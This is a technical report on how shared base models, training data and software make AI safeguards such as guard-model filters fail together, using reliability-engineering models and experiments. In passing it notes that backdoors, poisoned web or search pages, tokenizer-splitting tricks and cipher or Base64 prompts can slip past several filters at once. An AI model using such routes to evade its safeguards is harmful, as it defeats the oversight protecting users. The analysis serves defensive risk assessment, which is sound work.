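# Shared training data, base models and software as common causes of failure in AI systems

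## What a common cause is and what AI systems share

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components because of one shared cause. The nuclear industry led the study of these failures from the 1970s, because a reactor's safety depends on spare pumps, valves and power supplies, and one flaw can disable a part and its spares together. AI products now depend on similar backups. Companies put several safeguards around a model, each meant to stop a harmful output or action, and some customers keep a second supplier ready. But developers often build these models and safeguards from the same web text, openly published models and software.

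Suppose that two companies each sell a chat assistant to hospitals. Each company places one filter in front of its assistant to catch dangerous requests and another behind it to catch dangerous answers, so there are six models in all. Both companies built all their models from the same open base model, which another developer trained and published for others to adapt. Both also use the same inference library, the software that loads a trained model and runs it to answer requests. A hospital that buys both assistants to have a spare knows that it has two suppliers and four filters, but it cannot easily see which base model or library they use.

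The companies are imaginary, but real filters also share base models. Many are guard models, separate models that classify inputs or outputs as allowed or not. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has one version that judges a whole request or answer and another that checks an answer piece by piece as the assistant produces it (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models and listed the base model behind each. Meta's larger Llama Guard 3 model and NVIDIA's NemotronGuard are both built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B are both built on Qwen3-8B, which also wrote some of the answers that the guard models had to judge in the test.

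### Fault trees

Engineers use a standard diagram, the fault tree, to show how a product like the hospital's could fail. In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a fault tree starts from one undesired outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The causes where the analyst stops are called basic events. Gates connect the levels. Under an OR gate, the higher event happens if at least one of the lower events happens, and under an AND gate, it happens only if all of them do.

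For the hospital, one top event might be "neither assistant works". It has an AND gate under it, since both assistants must be down. Each assistant's outage has an OR gate under it: the servers lose power, the inference library crashes, or someone at the company makes a bad change. A second tree might have the top event "a harmful answer reaches a patient". Here an AND gate joins three basic events: the input filter passes the request, the assistant complies instead of refusing, and the output filter passes the answer.

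If the three safeguards under an AND gate each fail on one dangerous request in 100, and they fail independently, all three fail together on one dangerous request in a million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that if layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m<sub>i</sub>*, and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × *m*<sub>3</sub> and so on. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. But if each technique fails exactly when the others do, they all fail together one time in ten, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

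The AND gate itself is correct in both cases, because it states only that all the safeguards must fail. Multiplication needs more. The probability that filters A and B both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability that B fails given that A has failed. Putting plain P(B) in its place assumes that A's failure is no evidence about B's. In the hospital's case it plainly is evidence. If the input filter passed a request about a drug under a slang name because the base model never learned that name, the output filter probably does not recognise it either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts independence into its very description of defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that others hold if one fails. Whether a given set of layers fits the description is something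 that somebody has to check.

### Common cause, cascade and coincidence

Components can also fail together without a common cause. *Redundancy Killers*, a paper for system designers and safety analysts, distinguishes pairs of failures that are unrelated, pairs in which one failure caused the other, and pairs in which an outside event caused both. It is a coincidence if a burst pipe takes down the first company's assistant and an expired certificate takes down the second's. It is a cascade if the first goes down, its customers all move to the second, and the second collapses under the load. It is a common-cause failure if one bug in the inference library stops both. The remedies differ, since extra capacity at the second company would prevent the cascade but do nothing about the bug.

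Textbook definitions of a common cause failure differ in their details. After almost five decades of analysis, the field has no generally accepted definition, according to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lectures from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 counts only failures that bring down the whole system. A nuclear definition requires the components to be in a failed state at the same time or nearly so. Software can meet that timing condition even if the first incidents happen weeks apart, because a flaw may be present in every copy for months before then. NASA gives a mechanical example of check valves that workers installed backwards and nobody then tested. Its handbook uses the term only for shared causes that the fault tree does not already show as separate events. A wider sense, covering any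 shared cause, suits AI products better, because a customer seldom knows enough about them to include the shared cause in a fault tree.

Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several components to the root cause. They list "same software" as a coupling factor. In the hospital's case, the bug is the root cause and the common library is the coupling factor. A patch removes only that bug, but using a second library removes the coupling, which also protects against future bugs that the two libraries don't share.

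To correct the tree, the analyst adds an OR gate, so that a harmful answer reaches a patient if all three safeguards fail separately or if one shared cause defeats them all. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) points out that redundancy cannot then bring the probability of this outcome below the probability of the shared cause. That minimum depends on the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its redundant partners.

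### The layers that AI systems can share

Developers build an AI product in stages, and at every stage they can take over something that others use too.

The pretraining corpus comes first. It is a large collection of text, mostly from the web, that developers clean and use for pretraining. During pretraining, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and the training program adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, whenever it predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives most companies a good reason to adapt another developer's model. Rival developers who share no code may still train on copies of the same web pages. If someone plants a false claim or a hidden trigger on enough of those pages, models from all of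 these developers could absorb it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted that developers often choose such data for convenience, and called for research on how much similar data makes models fail in the same ways.

Developers also choose a tokenizer before pretraining. It splits text into units, such as words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each unit a number. The model receives only these numbers. Anyone who adapts the model normally keeps its tokenizer, because the weights work only with that numbering. They often also keep the chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. *CompanionSafe* (2026) compared three base models for a companion-chatbot filter, and trained and ran each with its native template. If a rare character makes the tokenizer split a dangerous word into meaningless pieces, it could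 hide the word from every filter with the same tokenizer, but this helps an attacker only if the assistant still interprets the word correctly.

Pretraining produces the base model, and sharing is easiest to document at this stage. Of the 18 guard models that Wu and colleagues tested, eight descend from Alibaba's Qwen models and six from Llama. A gap in the base model's knowledge, such as a language in which it saw little text, can pass to every model made from its weights. So can a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* compares such a flaw to a manufacturing fault in a part that goes into many cars or airplanes. The comparison describes the danger fairly, but common ancestry does not determine how a model will behave. For example, a guard model does not necessarily overlook harm in text from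 its close relatives. The scores of Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B on text from Qwen3 models were within two points of their scores on text from Google's Gemma 4 models.

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller set of examples, for a purpose such as polite conversation or sorting requests into safe and unsafe. Companies with different base models can fine-tune on the same data. HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, was used to train the first three generations of Meta's Llama Guard and also Google's ShieldGemma, which is built on Gemma 2. If the people who labelled a shared dataset had judged some kind of harm acceptable, filters from both companies could learn to allow it. Training data can also overlap with test data. Alibaba fine-tuned its guard model Octopus on a dataset named S-Eval, and Wu and colleagues drew their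 unsafe test prompts from S-Eval. A kind of attack that S-Eval lacks would therefore be missing from both the filter's training and that part of its test.

AI systems can share the software used to train and run them. If a training library had a bug that silently dropped the end of every long example, it would weaken every model fine-tuned with that library. An inference library runs the model once it is in use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), for example, used the inference library vLLM to serve models in a study that covered both Qwen3 language models and Qwen3Guard filters. Because one inference library can run models from many families, the same malformed request could crash the systems of two companies that had deliberately chosen different base models.

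Hosting means the computers and cloud services the product runs on. Many firms rent access to a provider's model and host nothing themselves, so an outage at the provider stops all of them. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which covers the British financial sector, argues that a sector can build up a shared dependency that no single firm can see or reduce on its own. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), written for insurers, is more hopeful because most application developers keep standby connections to other providers. These connections help when the fault lies inside one provider, but the hospital's second assistant was such a standby, and the library bug stopped it along with the first.

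Retrieval happens last, while the assistant is answering. The system fetches documents from a search service or a collection and gives them to the model, which can then use facts newer than its training data. A forged page that reaches the top of a popular search service's results could mislead every assistant that relies on the service, even if their base models differ. This can happen within hours, whereas a forged page in a pretraining corpus has no effect until someone trains a new model on it. The repair is also quicker, because removing the page from the search results requires no retraining.

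### Wrong answers, lost safeguards and lost service

A flaw in any of these layers can make products give wrong answers, lose their safeguards or stop working. *The AI Resilience Gap* lists systematic bias, outages and exploited vulnerabilities together as events that would hit every dependent firm at once. Estimating risk requires treating them separately, because people notice them at very different speeds.

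Lost service is obvious within minutes, and a spare product helps if it has different parts. Wrong answers give no obvious sign of failure, and a hospital that checks one assistant against the other may even be reassured when they agree, although both are repeating the same error from the same source. Lost safeguards can stay hidden longest, because the product still works well for ordinary users and only someone who sends a dangerous request finds the gap.

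The same bug can also have different effects in different products. If a fault in the inference library crashes every filter, a product that fails open lets requests pass unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks them and becomes unavailable.

### Shared assumptions

Two safeguards that share no parts may still fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people independently wrote programs from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

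The guard models that Wu and colleagues tested show something similar. On the full test set, NemotronGuard (from Llama 3.1), OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard (from GPT-OSS) and Qwen3Guard-8B all scored above 75 out of 100 on a measure that rewards a filter for catching unsafe text without flagging safe text. Some of the test prompts hid their meaning in a cipher or an encoding such as Base64, and on the reasoning that assistants produced in response to those prompts, all three scored below 6. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which has the same base model as Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 39. The base model explains little of this pattern. It seems likelier that most of the filters' makers assumed harmful text would arrive in readable form.

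Dung and Mai make a similar argument about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to try to give a model safe aims and behaviour. They judged seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, in an analysis they call exploratory and which relies more on argument than on experiment. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor share five of the seven conditions, partly because all three start from an ordinary pretrained model and rely on judging an answer being easier than producing one. The overlap is much smaller between debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which directly alters a model's internal activity. By Dung and Mai's ratings, only one condition clearly makes both fail: a model that behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to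 new situations.

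## How a shared component changes the probability that every safeguard fails

An analyst can add a shared cause to a fault tree with one more OR gate, but must then assign that cause a probability. Reliability engineers have several methods for doing this. They require different amounts of knowledge about the shared component and can lead to different conclusions about whether another safeguard is worth adding.

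### Explicit and implicit modelling

In explicit modelling, the analyst gives each known shared flaw its own basic event in the fault tree. Rausand and Lundteigen use the example of two sensors meant to detect high pressure. Each sensor can fail by itself, but solids can also plug the tap that serves both, or someone can miscalibrate both. The analyst adds the plugged tap and the miscalibration to the tree as separate events, each with its own probability.

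Suppose that an AI product has three safeguards that each miss 5% of attacks. They fail independently, except that all three run on one inference library, and for one attack in 1,000 the library is in a compromised state that disables them all. If *c* is the probability of the shared event and *q* is each safeguard's miss rate at other times, then

P(all three miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*<sup>3</sup> = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0011.

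This is nine times the 0.000125 expected if the safeguards failed independently. An explicit model can also account for cases where only some safeguards use the library. If the two filters use it but the assistant does not, an attack during the compromise still has to get past the assistant's refusals, and the probability falls to about 0.00017.

Implicit modelling uses a single event to stand for all the shared causes that the analyst cannot list. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, recommends this method for causes that engineers cannot observe in individual components, such as weaknesses in design or operating practice. The method therefore suits customers of AI companies, who seldom know what their suppliers share. But a single number for all shared causes does not show which part to replace.

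### The beta-factor model

The most widely used implicit model is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Let *Q* be the probability that a safeguard misses an attack, and let the beta factor, β, be the fraction of *Q* that comes from shared causes. The safeguard then misses an attack because of a shared cause with probability β*Q*, and because of its own faults with probability (1 − β)*Q*.

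The model assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard whenever it acts. All *n* safeguards can therefore fail in two ways. Either the shared cause acts, with probability β*Q*, or every safeguard fails through its own faults. Those faults are independent by assumption, so here the analyst may multiply, which gives ((1 − β)*Q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding the two gives

P(all *n* fail) ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

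The sum is slightly too high because it counts an attack twice if both things happen at once, but the error hardly matters when the probabilities are small.

If the three safeguards each miss 5% of attacks and a shared flaw causes one fifth of those misses, then β*Q* is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the term for independent failures is 0.04<sup>3</sup> = 0.000064. The probability that all three miss the same attack is therefore about 0.0101, or one in 99. That is about 80 times higher than the one in 8,000 expected if all their failures were independent.

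| Number of safeguards | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0116 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.010064 |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | 0.010003 |

If the safeguards failed independently, adding a fourth would cut the risk by 95%. With the shared flaw, it cuts the risk by only 0.6%, because the flaw defeats the fourth safeguard too, so adding it reduces only the small second term. Halving β to 0.1 reduces the risk much more, to 0.0051 with three safeguards.

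Jones gives one tenth as the typical share of failures that have a common cause (β). Even at that value, three safeguards fail together 41 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The one-tenth figure comes from conventional engineering, though, and filters built on the same base model may well share more of their failures. Engineers usually set β by expert judgement, checklists or failure records.

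The model also assumes that a common cause disables every component. As Rausand and Lundteigen point out, the shared term is therefore the same for a system that needs one working sensor out of two and for one that needs two out of three. The model can't represent a flaw that defeats two filters but not a third. Engineers have finer models for these cases, such as the alpha-factor model, which has separate parameters for failures of two components, three components and so on.

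Fleming's model also assumed identical components. When components differ, engineers use the geometric mean of their failure rates, which works only if the rates are similar. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of attacks and an assistant's refusals miss 20%. The geometric mean is 1.4%, and with β at 0.2, the shared term alone is 0.28%. But the two cannot fail together on 0.28% of attacks if the filter fails on only 0.1% of them. AI safeguards often differ this much, so an analyst should check that the calculated joint failure rate is no higher than the miss rate of the best safeguard.

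### Inputs that are hard for every safeguard

A beta factor is the same for all attacks, although some are much harder to catch than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this variation alone makes failures dependent, even if no two safeguards share a component.

Eckhardt and Lee were studying programs that different people write from one specification. They imagined a whole population of programmers and defined θ(*x*) as the proportion whose program would fail on input *x*. Later authors call θ the difficulty function. If two programmers work independently, the probability that both of their programs fail on a given input is θ(*x*)<sup>2</sup>. The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ<sup>2</sup> over all inputs. Since the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square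 of its average,

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)<sup>2</sup> + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the probability of joint failure would equal the squared mean. The true probability is never lower, because the variance cannot be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two probabilities are equal only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult.

Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and a safeguard misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it misses 41% of them. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05, as before. But two such safeguards both miss 0.9 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> + 0.1 × 0.41<sup>2</sup> = 0.0169 of attacks, almost seven times the 0.0025 expected if they failed independently. The difference, 0.0144, is the variance of the miss rate across attacks.

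When one safeguard misses an attack, that is evidence that the attack is hard to catch. If the first safeguard misses an attack, there is an 82% chance that the attack is one of the hard ones. The second safeguard's chance of missing it therefore rises from 5% to 34%, even though neither safeguard affects the other.

The gap between the actual joint failure rate and the rate expected under independence can be much wider when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and each of the rest causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0000336, but the actual probability is 0.0037, which is 110 times higher.

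Extra safeguards help more with the easy and hard attacks above than in the beta-factor model. The probability that every safeguard misses an attack is 0.0069 with three safeguards and 0.0028 with four. The fourth safeguard therefore removes 59% of the remaining risk, compared with 0.6% in the earlier example. The beta-factor formula is in effect an extreme case of Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which a small group of inputs always defeats every safeguard and all other inputs are equally difficult. Another layer doesn't help against attacks that no layer of its kind can catch. If each layer has some chance of catching even the hardest attacks, more layers keep reducing the risk, though far more slowly than if they failed independently.

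Majority voting can be riskier than relying on one assistant when most assistants would make the same mistake. Suppose a hospital puts each question to three assistants chosen at random and accepts the majority's answer. If 60% of assistants would get a particular question wrong in the same way, the majority will be wrong 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single assistant.

Two of the model's assumptions make it too optimistic for many AI products. One is that safeguards fail independently on any given input, once the input's difficulty is known. Littlewood and colleagues note that this is already a strong assumption for separate teams of programmers. It is even less plausible for two filters fine-tuned from the same weights, because they may share quirks that other filters lack.

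The other assumption is that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. An attacker who discovers which attacks are hard will stop sending the easy ones. If every attack is hard, each safeguard misses 41% and 6.9% get past all three, about 550 times the earlier figure from multiplication.

### Deliberate diversity

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, for example in different languages or with different ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

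P(both fail) = (mean of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (mean of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose safeguards A and B have the same miss rates as before, and 10% of attacks are hard for each, but no attack is hard for both. The probability that both miss an attack is then 0.0009, about a third of the 0.0025 it would be if their failures were independent. If half of the attacks that are hard for A are also hard for B, the probability is 0.0089, well above 0.0025. In this example, it falls below 0.0025 only if fewer than one in ten of the attacks that are hard for A are also hard for B.

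Some AI safeguards might come close to this. Most of the guard models that Wu and colleagues tested reasoned badly about prompts in ciphers and encodings. A tool that decodes text and then looks for dangerous words could do well on those prompts and badly on subtle requests in plain English, which a language model handles better. But this is a guess, and Littlewood and colleagues, who saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, recommend measuring the dependence.

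If two methods are equally reliable on average and any one working program is enough, using both methods is at least as good as using one method twice, even if the covariance is positive. Littlewood and Miller also found that it is best to spread the programs evenly across the methods, so a company with five filters and three equally good base models should build two filters on each of two models and one on the third.

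This result holds only if the methods are equally good. Pairing a filter with a very different one that misses far more attacks can work less well than using two copies of the better kind. The result also does not hold for majority voting among three programs, where diversity can increase the failure rate.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already using such programs as backups for each other, as in the Airbus A310, which had two programs to control its slats and flaps. Some advocates of this approach expected the failures to be independent, but no one had properly tested this.

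Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss it with one another. The students wrote 27 programs. Each had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

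In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence because the result was 100 standard deviations from the prediction.

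Contact between students probably doesn't explain the shared mistakes, because the ones Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Other programs tested whether three points lie on a line but missed one of the possible arrangements. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced most of the coincident failures to a few types of mistake.

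The result angered some supporters of the method. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent it, and his former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual classroom exercise, with too little testing and a problem too small to allow real diversity. They cited their own study of six programs in six languages, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

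In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was irrelevant, since two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published failure rates or tested for independence. It had also given its programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left them less room to differ. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, then analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

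Knight and Leveson's statistical argument was stronger than their critics'. The critics may have been right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but neither side had compared two processes on the same problem. Both sides relied on students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for the problem they had tested, not that backups were useless.

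The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average majority vote of three failed on about 40, which made voting about 17 times as reliable. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million and been more than 600 times as reliable as a single program. Some groups of three also failed more often than some single programs, so the average improvement isn't guaranteed for a particular system.

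The experiment gives little support to the hope that joint failures can be rarer than under independence. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from its data and found it positive. They found a negative correlation in data from another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used 23 models from several companies, inside five coding tools, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 tests. Over a million inputs, there were 429 on which two or more programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

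Using a different tool often did not prevent shared failures. In more than half of the pairs where programs from different tools both had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle around three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting a single bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. The remaining programs averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

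### Choosing a model for an AI system

An analyst can reasonably model a compromised inference library as an explicit event, because the flaw is either present or absent and a company can find out which of its safeguards use the library. A probability of 0.001 for this event might mean that the library is compromised for about nine hours a year, during which every attack gets through. That yearly average is a reasonable guide to the risk from accidental misuse, but it badly understates the risk from an attacker who planted the flaw and knows when it is active.

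The model of varying difficulty fits overlapping training data because the overlap is constant rather than occasional, and it leaves many models weak on the same slang, languages or disguises, to different degrees. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies Eckhardt and Lee's theory to AI models that write software and others that check it. It argues that such models share not only a hard problem but also similar training, which affects what is hard for each of them. Models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, according to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

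A shared base model may need both treatments. A backdoor that switches off every filter built on the model is an explicit event, while poor knowledge of a language makes some attacks harder for all the filters to catch. If the compromised library (probability 0.001) is added to three safeguards that face the easy and hard attacks above, the probability that all three fail is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0069, or about 0.0079. Most of that risk comes from the hard attacks, so replacing the library would reduce it only a little.

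The beta factor is best used for the causes that remain after the analyst has modelled every cause they can identify. β must then exclude any flaw that has been modelled as a separate event, or the analyst will count that flaw twice.

The difficulty function was nearly impossible to estimate for ordinary software, because nobody could afford to have dozens of teams write the same program. Estimating it is much cheaper for AI, because a tester can run many guard models on the same prompts and use the share of models that miss each prompt as a rough estimate of its difficulty. The estimate will be biased if the models are closely related, as many of the 18 in Wu and colleagues' test were.

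A company can also attack all the safeguards together and count how often they all fail. This avoids having to model how the failures depend on each other, but it takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. By the same rule, showing that three safeguards all fail at a rate no higher than 0.000125 would take about 37,000 attacks without a success, and the attacks would have to resemble those that the product will face in use. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify the assumption of independence at the far lower failure rates that aircraft software must meet.

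## Surveys of which models, data and software are shared

Analysts need to know what the products have in common before they can add a shared cause to a fault tree. Most of the public evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets for others to download. This evidence is fairly detailed for base models but much less so for training data and software.

### Base models

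In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942.1 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476.0 million, or 46% and 23% of the 2.04 billion downloads across all regions. Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025, when each had roughly 325 million.

Lambert and Brand also counted new derivatives, models that people make by fine-tuning or similarly modifying a base model's weights. Qwen's share of these rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Qwen's February figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, but its share had been at least 40% since May 2025.

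The probability that two new derivatives picked at random belong to the same family is the sum of the squared shares. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it to measure how concentrated a market is. For February 2026, Qwen and Llama alone bring it to 0.69<sup>2</sup> + 0.11<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.49, so two companies that each picked a new derivative at random would have had about an even chance of picking the same family.

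A family, however, contains more than one base model. The Qwen3 generation alone has 66 models, and those of different sizes have different weights. A backdoor in one model may be absent from the others, but they might share a gap in their training data.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider group of 851,000 models of all types, including image generators and classifiers, with 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI made up 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration fell after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, when thousands of hobbyists began to publish their own variants. It rose again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen reached 14% of recent downloads.

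That 14% is compatible with Lambert and Brand's much higher figure for Qwen. Longpre and colleagues included many models that do not generate text and counted at most one download per user per day, and for this figure they left out models more than a year old. Their data also end before most of Qwen's growth.

### Family trees

Hugging Face lets developers tag a model with the name of its parent, and researchers can join these tags into family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) does this for 1.86 million models. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Five of Granite's 18 children are fine-tuned versions, and the rest are quantizations, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 have descendants.

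A company that picks a fifth-generation model may know the model's immediate parent but not the IBM model at the root. Merging makes flaws even harder to trace, because a merged model combines the weights of several parents and could inherit a flaw from any of them.

Laufer and colleagues compared details in models' tags and documentation, such as the licence and supported languages. They found that models in the same family resemble each other, and that two siblings usually have more in common than a parent and child. These similarities are not evidence that siblings give the same wrong answers.

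The trees also depend on tags that developers fill in themselves, and a missing tag makes a derivative look like an independent model. Model cards, the pages where developers describe their models, often cannot supply the missing information, because only 67% of the models have one and the cards tend to get shorter from parent to child.

### Why downloads are a poor measure of deployment

Hugging Face download counts can differ greatly from how much a model is used. A company can download a model once, copy it to thousands of servers and answer millions of requests a day, but Hugging Face counts only one download. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds hundreds of downloads a month without serving any customers. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that the inference library vLLM automatically downloaded a small model called OPT-125M for its software tests, although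 hardly anyone was using that model.

Download counts favour small models, which are cheap to run and convenient for testing. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, including the weights) account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral.

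Counts of processed text give a different ranking. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, measures use in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Among the open models in its monthly top ten, DeepSeek had 31.1% of tokens in January 2026 and Xiaomi had 27.2%, almost all from a model released the month before. Llama's share had fallen from 37.4% to zero in a year, which means only that no Llama model made the top ten.

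Lambert and Brand argue that downloads are still a reasonable guide because other measures show the same trends. The measures agree on the shift from American to Chinese models, but not on the ranking of individual model families, which matters more for common-cause failures. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter the less reliable source because its users and selection of models are unrepresentative. Neither measure covers a company that runs a model privately on its own servers.

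The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, and they suggest people may use it for content moderation. If many websites rely on it, an image it misses could get past the filters on all of them.

### Commercial use

Some of the best evidence of what companies run comes from an investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published in November 2026. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026), the three companies used Chinese open models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

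Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them easily but estimated that replacing one, which was embedded in a larger system, would take six months.

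Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers, so this use would not have appeared in sales figures. The House Homeland Security Committee also notes that companies can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing where it came from.

The committees chose only three companies, too few for a survey, and chose them to support a case for American alternatives. Their evidence shows that Qwen's popularity extends to large commercial products, but not what share of such products use it.

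### Training data

Rival developers have often drawn training data from the same web pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies billions of pages and publishes them for free. OpenAI reported in 2020 that filtered Common Crawl pages made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, and Wikipedia another 3%. Meta reported in 2023 that the mix for its first Llama model was 67% Common Crawl, 15% C4 (a dataset Google had filtered from Common Crawl) and 4.5% Wikipedia.

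Most of the text for both models therefore came from one organisation's crawls, but not necessarily from the same pages, because OpenAI and Meta used different crawls and filtered them differently. To reach both models, a planted page would have had to be online during both sets of crawls and pass both filters. Wikipedia is smaller, and developers usually include nearly all of it in a given language, so an error there is more likely to reach every model.

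It has become harder to find out which models share training data. Longpre and colleagues used trained annotators to examine 2,875 of the most downloaded models. Models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and earlier, but about 39% by 2025. For Llama 3, Meta said only that the data came from publicly available sources.

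Dataset tags on Hugging Face are of little help in identifying shared training data. The most common tag in Laufer and colleagues' data is "imagefolder", which describes a way of loading pictures from a folder and does not identify the pictures.

### Software

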